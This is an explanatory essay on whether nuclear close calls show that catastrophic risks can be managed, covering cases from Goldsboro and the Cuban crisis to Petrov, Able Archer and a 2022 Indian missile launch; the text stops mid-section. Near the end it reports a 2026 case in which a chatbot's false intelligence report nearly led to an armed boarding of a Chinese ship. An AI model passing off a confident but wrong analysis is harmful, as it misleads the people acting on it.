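# Can near misses teach us to manage catastrophic risks? The evidence of the nuclear age

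## What does it mean to learn from a near miss?

A nuclear close call is an event that could have led to the use of nuclear weapons but did not. Historians have documented dozens, including false alarms of missile attack, accidents with live warheads, and crises in which leaders discussed a nuclear strike. Yet no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. People disagree about whether governments learned to handle the weapons over those eighty years or got lucky.

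In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) called the decades without nuclear use a "stunning achievement" or, if not that, "stunning good fortune". He recalled that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had called thermonuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals, and that nobody seemed to think this was exaggerated.

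Scholars who have since reviewed the incidents still disagree. Pelopidas, in the Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort*, reads the declassified documents, testimonies and interviews as evidence of luck. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons had been prudent. He judged that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

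The political scientist Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, gives a shorter list, with twelve occasions on which leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons and thirteen close calls of accidental or unauthorised use. He deliberately made the criteria broad, because he would rather include a case that later proves irrelevant than leave out one that matters. A case counts among the twelve if even one senior leader advocated nuclear use in a high-level meeting, and among the thirteen if a single false alert reached senior commanders. Any count of close calls depends on choices like these, so it helps to define a near miss.

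### Near misses, precursors and safeguards

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, the management researchers Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) study near misses as events that had a real chance of ending in disaster but by luck did not, which they call "chance-dependent good outcomes". One of their examples is a leak that caused no explosion, partly because nobody happened to be welding nearby.

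Tinsley and colleagues deliberately exclude last-minute heroic rescues from their definition of a near miss, but some of the best-known episodes in nuclear history depended on a single officer who refused to treat an alarm as an attack or to agree to a launch. These episodes count under a slightly wider definition of a near miss, or close call, as an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, at least partly by chance. The officer's good judgement was not chance, but it may well have been chance that this officer was on duty.

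Medicine uses the term even more broadly. The definition in the National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) covers any error that could have harmed a patient but did not "as a result of chance, prevention, or mitigation". That includes both a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches at a routine check and one that never reaches the patient because a nurse drops the vial. The difference matters when judging how safe the hospital is, because the pharmacist's check would probably catch the same mistake again, but the dropped vial was luck.

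The same question arises with weapons. In September 1980 a dropped socket punctured the fuel tank of an American Titan II missile, which exploded in its silo and threw out its nine-megaton warhead. The warhead did not detonate, and Arms Control Wonk (2019), a blog on arms control, credits its safety features. If that is right, the absence of a nuclear explosion is evidence of good design, though the accident reflects poorly on the maintenance. Like this one, most real incidents involve both luck and safeguards, and much of the dispute over the nuclear record is about how much each contributed.

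An accident precursor is an event that completes part of a known sequence leading to an accident. A backup pump's failed test at a nuclear power station is a precursor even if the main pump runs perfectly all year. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes a near miss as an almost complete sequence, in which one further event would have produced the accident. Gnoni, Marais and Saleh treat the difference as a matter of degree, so that the further a sequence runs before something interrupts it, the better the name "near miss" fits.

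To call an event a precursor, then, we have to know the sequence that leads to the accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees power reactors, uses the word only for events above a certain severity, such as the complete failure of a safety system. Engineers can also define a precursor as an event with at least a given probability of leading to an accident. The National Academy of Engineering warns that a precise definition may be impossible for technologies that are new or that nobody has yet analysed quantitatively. Nuclear war is a hard case for a similar reason. Engineers can list many of the ways a reactor core could melt, but the routes to war are harder to list because they depend on what frightened people decide.

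### Two kinds of learning

"Learning from near misses" can mean two things, and much of the argument over the nuclear record comes from running them together.

Learning to estimate means using past events to judge how likely a disaster is. A motor insurer can use its claims to estimate accurately how often nineteen-year-old drivers crash without making the roads any safer.

Learning to prevent means using past events to find and remove causes of disaster. A cook who notices a tea towel scorching beside the gas ring and starts hanging it across the kitchen has removed one possible cause of a house fire. But the cook still doesn't know whether the chance of a kitchen fire this year is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

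Near misses can in principle serve both purposes. The National Academy of Engineering points out that a precursor may reveal a way of failing that nobody had thought of, which helps prevent accidents. Precursors are also much more common than accidents, so a change in their number can show whether a system is getting safer or more dangerous long before there are enough accidents to tell.

But preventing failures makes it harder to estimate how likely they are. Each repair changes the system, so the old count of failures describes a system that no longer exists. A falling count may mean either that fewer things are going wrong or that fewer people are reporting them.

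People can also learn the wrong lesson from a near miss. An article on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, gives the example of a house that survives a mudslide because of where some trees happen to stand. The owner can conclude that the hillside is dangerous, or that the house is safe. Tinsley and colleagues found that people take bigger risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. In the first case, the near miss leaves them with a worse estimate of the risk than if they had no experience at all.

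### Deterrence and the minutes available

Nuclear deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by threatening retaliation so terrible that no enemy would risk it. Scouras (2021) explains in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* that American planners during the Cold War judged their forces against the hardest case they could think of, a massive surprise attack on the weapons themselves and the system for commanding them. Both superpowers spread their weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers so that no first strike could destroy them all.

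They also built early-warning systems, made up of satellites, radars and computers that detect an incoming missile attack. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records, dates the first American missile-warning radars to the early 1960s. The radars gave commanders about fifteen minutes' notice. Warning satellites followed in the early 1970s.

Early warning made it possible to launch on warning, which means firing missiles on a report of attack, before any warhead has landed. Missiles in fixed silos are easy targets, and launching them early prevents their destruction on the ground. ("Launch under attack" is a closely related term, which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined identically during the Cold War.) The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. That leaves more time to establish what is happening,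 but it means absorbing nuclear explosions first.

The danger in launching on warning is that the warning may be false, and a ballistic missile, unlike a bomber, can't be recalled. Both the United States and Russia have received mistaken warnings of attack, according to the National Security Archive. In 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to confirm that an attack was under way. He advised dropping the option from the war plan, but his superiors kept it. President Reagan later directed that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners unsure what it would do.

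There is little time to catch such a mistake. The US Congressional Research Service estimates that a long-range missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the American coast perhaps half that. To launch its own missiles before the warheads arrive, the United States would have to detect the attack, assess it, get the president's decision and carry out the launch within that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. But the president does not have to launch in that time. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that American forces could strike back even after a first strike hit them, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack.

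An alert level measures how ready forces are to fight. The American scale, DEFCON, runs from 5 in normal times to 1 when nuclear war is imminent. Raising the level makes a force harder to catch by surprise, but it can look to the other side like preparation for an attack. Many weapons stand ready even in peacetime. According to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*, an annual survey from a Stockholm peace research institute, nine states held about 12,187 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026 and kept 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, mounted on ballistic missiles.

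### The argument from survival

The hopeful reading of the record, which can go by the name of the argument from survival, has four premises:

1. Close calls revealed faults in weapons, warning systems and the handling of crises.
2. Governments fixed those faults and set precedents for behaving more carefully.
3. As a result, the danger of nuclear war fell.
4. Humanity can manage other grave risks in the same way.

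d'Ambruoso (2021), in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, makes much of this case. He argues that nuclear crises have sobered everyone who went through them and forced states to learn mutual accommodation in order to survive. The products of that learning include hotlines between capitals and periods of détente. He adds that non-use has held across many different leaders, states and eras, which would be surprising if it depended on the particular circumstances of one of them.

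Others take the fourth step. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for artificial intelligence. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj offers the nuclear power industry's self-regulation as a blueprint for AI companies.

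Premises 1 and 2 are about learning to prevent, and historians can check them incident by incident. Premise 3 is an estimate of how the danger after the repairs compares with the danger before them. Historians cannot work out either level of danger from a list of repairs, however long. A government might fix every fault it found while building new weapons with new faults.

Tertrais's reading gives the argument less support than one might expect. If most of the incidents were never close to war, that is reassuring about the people in charge, but it also means they had less to learn from the incidents. Officials may have been prudent all along, or frightening experiences may have made them so. Either could explain the peace, but only the second would mean that officials learned from near misses.

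Critics raise two main difficulties with the argument. One is that trial and error cannot manage a one-shot risk, meaning a risk whose first full failure would leave no acceptable chance to correct the mistake. This one-shot objection counts most directly against premise 4. When an airliner crashes, investigators look for the cause and the industry changes its aircraft or its procedures. After a full-scale nuclear war there might be nobody able to do the equivalent, and the harm would be unacceptable even if there were. A defender can reply that near misses are valuable because they allow learning without the accident. The National Academy of Engineering calls them "inexpensive learning opportunities", and considers them especially important for organisations that have never had a major accident. The disagreement is then over how many of the routes to disaster produce a near miss first, since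 the others give no chance to learn in time.

The other difficulty, the base-rate problem, concerns evidence and counts against premise 3. A base rate is how often an event happens in a defined class of cases or period of time, such as house fires per thousand homes per year. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, but that record is compatible with very different levels of danger. If the risk had been one in a hundred every year, the world would still have had about a 45 percent chance of getting through eighty years without a nuclear war.

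Counting close calls instead of wars gives us more data, but we still can't calculate the probability of war, because nobody has observed how often a close call turns into one. Bennett also notes that governments have very strong incentives to hide their close calls, so the known cases give only a lower bound on the total. He contrasts nuclear close calls with incidents in airline safety and anaesthesia, which are frequent enough to study and which few people cause on purpose. Studying those incidents has made bad outcomes considerably rarer. In twelve of the twenty-five cases on his nuclear list, leaders considered using the weapons deliberately.

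## What happened in the nuclear close calls, and how close were they?

Researchers' counts of the close calls since 1945 differ widely. Bennett's two lists together contain twenty-five, and the Chatham House report that Pelopidas wrote with three colleagues contains thirteen. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018), from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has the longest list, with sixty incidents.

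Much of the gap comes from the groups' different criteria. Pelopidas and his colleagues looked for cases in which misjudgement or misperception nearly led to the use of a nuclear weapon, so they left out accidents with warheads. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, during which President Kennedy was briefed on a plan for a nuclear first strike. They thought the two sides were hedging against each other and had not misread each other. Bennett's broader criteria include Berlin, as well as any crisis in which a leader raises the alert level of nuclear forces, even if only to make a surprise attack harder.

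Baum and colleagues included a much wider range of incidents, because they were building a model of fourteen ways a nuclear war could start and wanted examples of each. Their sixty incidents include the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Falklands War, North Korean threats to turn the South Korean president's residence into a "sea of fire", and an attempt by the Islamic State to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist.

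They also differ in what they count as one case. Bennett treats the 1962 Cuban missile crisis as one entry on his list of possible accidental or unauthorised uses, although he notes that it contained twelve separate incidents. (He gives the list's total as thirteen but prints fourteen entries.) Pelopidas and colleagues split the crisis into three. Baum and colleagues list the crisis itself and four incidents within it.

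Even the long list is incomplete. Baum and colleagues found no case of a nuclear weapon nearly detonating by accident on foreign soil, though an American bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near the Spanish village of Palomares in 1966. Bennett includes a similar crash in Greenland but omits the North Carolina crash that alarmed the Pentagon most. Seven episodes appear on all three lists: the Cuban crisis, a false warning sent through a captured spy just after that crisis, the 1973 Middle East war, a 1979 false alarm, the Able Archer exercise of 1983, the Soviet coup of 1991 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995.

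Secrecy skews all of these counts. Most known close calls involve the United States, and Bennett attributes this partly to its having declassified more documents than any other government. Researchers know least about China, North Korea, India, Pakistan, Israel, France and Britain. Some of those states have weaker warning systems and less time to decide.

A longer list of incidents is therefore not evidence of a more dangerous history. Baum and colleagues decline to rate how close any of their sixty incidents came to war, because experts disagree about it. Judging that requires examining each case to see what failed, which barriers remained and what stopped the sequence of events.

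### The Goldsboro bomb

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber lost a wing, went into a spin and broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two hydrogen bombs fell out. One broke apart when it hit the ground because its parachute had failed. The other came down largely intact after going through most of the steps that lead to a nuclear explosion.

Accounts differ on how many of its safety devices failed: Baum and colleagues say five of six, while Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, says three of four and identifies the one that worked as a low-voltage switch. Either way, a single device prevented an explosion that Katzenstein puts at 260 times the power of the bombs dropped on Japan. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said afterwards that the country had escaped by "the failure of two wires to cross".

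Some of the safety devices counted as failed were there to check that the bomb had really left an aircraft, and it had. They responded correctly to a situation their designers had not planned for. But the barriers were never independent of each other. A single event, the aircraft coming apart, got the bomb past several of them at once, so the six devices gave much less protection than six independent ones would have.

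It is unclear how reliable the last barrier was. Katzenstein notes that the same type of switch failed more than twenty times over the next twenty years. That is disturbing, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many times the switch worked. More reassuringly, Bennett points out that the United States has had thirty-six serious accidents with nuclear weapons and no accidental nuclear explosion.

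Goldsboro came very close to a catastrophe, but not obviously to a nuclear war. An explosion in North Carolina would have led to war only if someone in Washington had mistaken it for a Soviet attack and retaliated. There was no acute crisis that week, and the Air Force would soon have known that one of its own bombers was missing.

### October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October and assembled an invasion force in Florida. The crisis ended on 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

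Many of the incidents that worry historians happened far from either leader. On 25 October a sentry at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, the alarm for nuclear war rang instead. Pilots ran to their nuclear-armed aircraft and were already moving when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

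Two days later Captain Charles Maultsby was flying an American U-2 spy plane near the North Pole to collect air samples when he lost his way, because the northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars. He strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. The American command in Alaska sent two fighters to bring him home. Because forces there were on heightened alert, crews had replaced the fighters' ordinary missiles with nuclear ones. Each pilot flew alone and, as Pelopidas and colleagues explain, could physically fire the nuclear missiles without anyone's permission. About an hour and forty minutes after the U-2 crossed the border, McNamara learned that it was missing.

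Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided clear of Soviet airspace, and the two sets of fighters never met. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the Soviet side could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Distance, fuel and the discipline of individual pilots were the remaining barriers to the first nuclear shot. The incident is not among the sixty that Baum and colleagues collected.

The most famous episode of the crisis involved four submarines that the Soviet navy had sent towards Cuba on 1 October, all carrying nuclear torpedoes. Washington told Moscow that the US Navy planned to drop small practice depth charges to force submarines to the surface, but nobody passed this on to the submarine commanders.

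On or around 27 October, American ships found one of the four, the B-59, and began dropping the charges. Its crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have broken out. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, said that Savitsky ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo and shouted that they would die but sink the Americans too. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer of similar standing, talked him out of it, and the submarine surfaced.

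The communications had failed, and so had the captain's judgement, at least for a few minutes. The main barrier left was a rule that a third officer, Arkhipov, had to agree to fire along with the captain and the political officer. On the other three submarines, the agreement of those two was enough. In some versions of the story, Arkhipov was the only one of the three who refused.

Each part of this account has its doubters. Sources conflict on whether the officers had authority to fire without an order from Moscow. Pelopidas and colleagues report that the captains had standing orders to use the torpedoes if depth charges ruptured the hull or if the boat came under fire on the surface, but neither had happened. B-59's communications officer later said that Arkhipov did calm the captain down, but that the crew never came close to launching on purpose. The officer was more worried about an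 accident.

In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas), the historian Sergey Radchenko points out that the story rests on contradictory oral testimony. He agrees with another historian that the chance of Savitsky's actions starting a nuclear war was "exceedingly small".

Events on a sister submarine, B-130, make the sceptical reading more plausible. Its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, also had his torpedoes readied, but mainly because he feared that the political officer would report him for seeming reluctant. An order to prepare a torpedo could therefore be partly for show. Savitsky may have meant his order, or he may have been exhausted and shouting.

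Bennett says that a better estimate of how close this came to nuclear war would require knowing whether Arkhipov usually won arguments with Savitsky, how seriously the other captains considered firing, and how Kennedy would have responded if a nuclear torpedo had destroyed an American ship. Kennedy might have held back, though he would have been under enormous pressure to retaliate. Even if Savitsky had fired, a general war would have required several further decisions.

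### Was the whole crisis less dangerous than people think?

Radchenko extends his doubts from the submarine to the whole crisis. The surviving Soviet records contain no sign that Khrushchev intended to authorise a nuclear strike from Cuba. When Fidel Castro hinted at one, Khrushchev was horrified and thought Castro had lost his head. Khrushchev had lived through the Second World War, in which one of his sons died. Kennedy was a veteran too, and had recently read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of how governments blundered into war in 1914. On this reading, both men were always likely to look for a way out of the crisis.

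The remaining danger was that someone lower down would fire without permission. General Issa Pliyev commanded the Soviet force in Cuba, which had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Some historians have argued that Moscow let him decide whether to use them, based on instructions that were drafted on 8 September but never signed or sent. According to Radchenko, the Kremlin expressly forbade Pliyev to use any nuclear weapon on 22 October and later repeated the ban. Radchenko concludes that Pliyev probably never had the authority, but admits that the remaining uncertainty matters a lot.

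Katzenstein finds the same crisis much more alarming. At a conference in Havana in 1992, McNamara learned that 40,000 Soviet troops had been in Cuba, where American planners had assumed 10,000. He also learned that short-range nuclear weapons had already arrived and that the local commander had controlled them for several days. McNamara had to grab the table to steady himself, and he said that an American invasion would almost certainly have led to nuclear war.

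The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Radchenko is writing about what Pliyev had permission to do, while McNamara was thinking about what Soviet troops could physically have done if an American army had landed. An order from Moscow was a real barrier, but nobody knows how reliably troops under bombardment would have obeyed it. The order would have been tested only if Kennedy had invaded, and the deal of 28 October meant that he did not have to. British military chiefs, meeting the day before the deal, had heard that the invasion was two days away.

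The argument that the risk was very small is strongest against the idea that either leader would have chosen nuclear war, and weaker against the idea that an invasion could have led to a war neither wanted. Kennedy put the odds of war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even, though Stigler (2016) acknowledges in *The Danger of False Peril* that this may have been too pessimistic.

### Two alarms in the autumn of 1983

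By 1983 relations between the superpowers were at their worst for twenty years. In early September Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner, mistaking it for an American spy plane. On 26 September Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre outside Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites.

The system reported an American missile launch, then four more, and marked the warning as highly reliable. Petrov's instructions were to report any apparent attack to his superiors. He decided that it was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. He distrusted the system, five missiles seemed too few for a first strike, and radar operators told him that they could see nothing to confirm the launches. He later described the decision as a "50–50" guess. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. (Baum and colleagues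 mention only one missile.)

The failure here was technical, and Petrov was the barrier that stopped it, but other barriers remained. His job was to report an attack, and he could not order a launch. If he had passed the warning on, senior officers would have seen the same five missiles and the same lack of confirmation from radar. For a nuclear war to follow, the political leadership would then have had to decide to launch on that evidence.

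Those later barriers offer only limited reassurance, though, because the people further up would have had even less time than Petrov and would have received the alarm with an officer's endorsement. They might also have had less reason to doubt it. Katzenstein notes that Petrov specialised in the system's software and was the only member of his team with a civilian education, which may have made him more willing to disregard instructions. Much of the detail comes from Petrov's recollections, but the false alarm itself is not in serious doubt.

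The other scare of that autumn, Able Archer, is the most disputed case. From 7 to 11 November, NATO staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, as they did every year. Unusually, the 1983 exercise followed a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe, participants simulated a climb through every DEFCON level, and aircraft taxied out with realistic dummy warheads. It also began on a major Soviet holiday, when Soviet planners thought an attack especially likely, and while the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was in hospital.

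Soviet forces reacted in ways they had not reacted to earlier exercises. Some nuclear units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and crews reportedly moved about half of the Soviet Union's 150 mobile intermediate-range missiles out of their bases and camouflaged them. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, wrongly told its stations abroad that American forces had gone on alert. American commanders noticed at least some of this activity but decided not to raise their own alert level. Katzenstein partly credits the instinct of one of them, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots. The exercise finished on schedule.

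Some evidence suggests that Soviet leaders really thought NATO was about to attack. Britain's main informant, the KGB officer Oleg Gordievsky, reported serious alarm. In 1990 the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, after about a hundred interviews, concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Rainer Rupp, an East German spy inside NATO, later said that Moscow had been completely convinced. He also said he had told his handlers that he could see no preparations for war, which may have calmed them.

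Revisionist historians have since found very little in the archives to support this. The relevant records of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, do not mention Able Archer or a possible surprise attack. Several of the most senior officials of the time, including Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, denied any knowledge of preparations to strike first. If the Kremlin had believed that a nuclear attack was days away, someone would probably have recorded or remembered it. The American board wrote its report before the archives opened, and the claims of former spies are hard to check. Moscow also had a motive to exaggerate its fear, since frightened Western voters might have turned against new American missiles in Europe.

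The revisionists' case is strong but has limits. Many Soviet military and intelligence files remain closed, and some discussions may have taken place at Andropov's bedside without minutes. Akhromeyev did not remember Able Archer by name, but he remembered the larger series of exercises it belonged to, which he considered the most dangerous that NATO held. In 2021 the American government released intelligence indicating that the commander of a Soviet air army in Eastern Europe had ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

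This evidence makes it unlikely that the Kremlin was about to order an attack. It is harder to rule out a terrible mistake by someone lower in the chain of command who had armed aircraft and a false report of an American alert. Historians have studied that possibility much less than they have studied what the Politburo believed.

### Errors in calmer times

On 25 January 1995, after the Cold War had ended, Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket from Norway's northern coast. To Russian radar operators, it resembled a missile fired from a submarine. Such a missile could have been meant to explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar operators.

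Baum and colleagues report that Russian nuclear forces went on full alert. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. During the alert, Russian satellites detected no further launches, and officers declared a false alarm.

The radar correctly detected a real rocket, so Katzenstein isn't quite right to present the episode as the malfunction of a supposedly foolproof system. The failure was that a message went astray inside the Russian bureaucracy. Satellites, a second and independent source of information, settled the matter.

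There are good reasons to doubt that this case came near to war. Relations with the United States were far better than in 1983, and a single rocket from Norway would have been an odd way to begin an attack. The story of the briefcase comes from Yeltsin himself, and Katzenstein is unsure whether Yeltsin opened it or ran out of time. Bennett thinks that false alarms outside a crisis are unlikely to lead to nuclear use, though they expose faults that could be far more dangerous during one. Still, unlike Petrov's, this false alarm apparently reached a head of state who could order a launch.

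On 9 March 2022, too late for any of the three lists, India accidentally launched a supersonic cruise missile from one of its bases. The missile crossed the border and came down near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. On 11 March India's defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. The air force later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure, so human error also played a part.

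In this case the missile had already left its launcher, and no safeguard on the Indian side could stop the sequence. The outcome then depended on the judgement of Pakistani commanders, who had tracked an unexplained missile from a nuclear-armed rival and did not retaliate. It helped that there was only one missile, that it did little damage and that the two countries were not in a crisis. Nobody disputes the launch, but Pakistan questioned India's explanation, complained that India had not warned it immediately and asked for a joint investigation, which it did not get.

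The most recent case began in spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran. An intelligence report prepared with a chatbot circulated in the American military, falsely claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

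An analyst had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which retells CNN's account, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. It looked like any other report, so its readers had no obvious reason to be suspicious.

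In response to the report, commanders drew up plans for armed troops to board the ship. Military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts that officials then found that the claim came from a chatbot and was wrong, and called off the operation. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and the military had no common standard for catching them.

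One source told CNN that the false report "almost started a war", which seems too strong. An armed boarding would very probably have caused a serious dispute with China, but a dispute over a cargo ship is many steps away from a nuclear exchange, and nobody reported any change in the readiness of nuclear forces. The evidence is also thin, since the story depends on four anonymous sources, and AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying. If the account is accurate, only the last check before the boarding worked, and only because someone reread the report in time.

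### What counts as close?

Sceptics generalise from cases like these. Gavin (2020) suggests in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. Baum and colleagues read Tertrais as holding that even that crisis posed no such threat.

The best argument for this view is that officers weigh a warning against whatever else they know. In 1960 a new American radar in Greenland reported, with a stated certainty of 99.9 percent, that Soviet missiles were on their way. It had detected the rising moon. The officers in charge had no other sign of an attack, and they knew that Khrushchev was visiting the United Nations in New York, where an attack would have put him in danger, so they concluded that the radar was wrong. Their common sense was enough to stop the sequence, although the system had failed completely if only technical barriers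 are counted.

But common sense offers much less protection in a crisis, when an attack is no longer absurd. Bennett adds that crises also shorten the time for decisions and lead commanders to relax safeguards. On 28 October 1962, the last day of the Cuban crisis, American radar operators mistakenly reported a missile heading for Florida, and found out they were wrong when nothing exploded. The danger of a false alarm depends heavily on its timing, which is mostly luck. The moonrise happened to come in a quiet week, and Petrov's alarm in a tense month.

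Pelopidas and his colleagues often see disobedience where Tertrais sees prudence. They stress that individuals have repeatedly prevented disaster by disobeying instructions, and doubt that this can go on indefinitely. Both descriptions fit Petrov. But if safety depends on an officer breaking the rules, it matters a great deal whether most officers would have done the same, and we can't learn that from one case.

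The sources are unreliable and can exaggerate or understate the danger. Radchenko observes that historians gain readers by making a crisis sound terrifying, and may feel it is responsible to do so. People who took part also have reasons to exaggerate. When East Germany's secret police shredded their files in 1989, they spared documents that made their agents look like peacemakers. But evidence of official mistakes can take decades to come out. Many analysts once thought that Kennedy and Khrushchev had been in full control in October 1962, but the documents and testimony that emerged later mostly suggested that they had not.

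### The cases side by side

| Case | What failed | Barriers left | What stopped it | How disputed is the account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro crash, 1961 | The aircraft, then all but one of the bomb's safety devices | One switch; after an explosion, the judgement of American leaders | The switch held | Little dispute about the crash; accounts differ on how many devices failed |
| U-2 over Siberia, 1962 | Navigation; control over nuclear-armed fighters | The discipline of individual pilots; Soviet restraint | The plane glided out of Soviet airspace before the fighters met | Little dispute about the flight; the chance of escalation is unknown |
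| Submarine B-59, 1962 | Communications with Moscow; possibly the captain's judgement | The consent of other officers; Kennedy's response to an attack | Arkhipov calmed the captain and the submarine surfaced | Heavily: witnesses disagree on whether a launch was ever close |
| Petrov false alarm, 1983 | Warning satellites | Radar, senior officers and political leaders | Petrov judged the alarm false | Little dispute about the alarm; more about what his superiors would have done |
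| Able Archer, 1983 | Soviet intelligence; possibly Soviet judgement of NATO's intentions | Control over local commanders; restraint on both sides | American commanders did not match the Soviet alert, and the exercise ended | Very heavily: good evidence of an alert, little that the Kremlin expected an attack |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Norway's notice did not reach the radar operators | Satellites and Yeltsin's judgement | Satellites detected no further launches | Moderately: Yeltsin's role and the level of alert are uncertain |
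| Indian missile, 2022 | Maintenance procedures and launch safeguards | Pakistani restraint | The unarmed missile did little damage and Pakistan did not retaliate | Little dispute about the launch; Pakistan questioned India's explanation |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | A chatbot's answer and the analyst's checking | Review by other officials; after a boarding, diplomacy | Officials re-examined the report and cancelled the boarding | Uncertain: the account depends on four anonymous sources |

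## What did governments change after the close calls?

The case that governments learned from their close calls is stronger than it may seem. Ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, a direct line connected Washington and Moscow. After a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland in 1968, the US Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed aircraft in the air around the clock. By the end of the 1980s, the superpowers were warning each other before missile tests, and their navies had rules for encounters at sea. Both had also lost wars to much weaker opponents without using a nuclear weapon.

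It is harder to say whether these changes count as learning from near misses. Some may already have been under way before the close call. Some changes remove a fault, while others only make it easier for two governments to talk once something has gone wrong.

### Nuclear learning

*Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, by the political scientist Joseph Nye (1987), is the standard version of the optimistic argument. Nye thought that what officials had come to believe, and the rules that followed from those beliefs, helped explain relations between the superpowers, which most scholars explained by relative power. He found rules that constrained parts of the rivalry, but no single set that governed all of it. He identified five areas in which the two sides had learned, to different degrees: the destructive power of the weapons, the problems of controlling them, their spread to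 other states, the stability of the arms race, and the kinds of forces that deter an attack.

Nye distinguished simple learning, in which a government finds better means to the same goal, from complex learning, in which it changes the goal itself. Fitting a better lock to a bomb is simple learning. Complex learning is more difficult, and an example is a government that stops trying to win a nuclear war and starts working with its enemy to avoid one.

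People within the same government can draw different lessons from nuclear danger. Nye quotes a Soviet general who wrote in 1965 that there was "no more dangerous illusion" than the belief that thermonuclear war could still serve politics. A Soviet lieutenant colonel warned that ruling out victory in advance would lead to "moral disarmament". Both men served the same state, so it is hard to say what the Soviet Union as a whole had learned by then. Knopf, who has reviewed the later research on nuclear learning, adds that anyone who wants to prevent nuclear war should ask whether rival countries have learned the same lesson. If one government concludes that nuclear danger calls for restraint and its rival concludes that it makes threats more effective, the world may be no safer, even though both have learned something.

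Near misses contributed little to much of what Nye describes. Officials could learn from tests and Hiroshima how destructive hydrogen bombs were. The close calls matter most to his second area, control.

### Precedents and the habit of not using the weapons

A second version of the argument, which Schelling made in his Nobel lecture, is that each year without nuclear use strengthened a convention against it, which leaders then hesitated to be the first to break. American presidents did change how they talked about nuclear weapons. Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Nine years later Lyndon Johnson said there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon.

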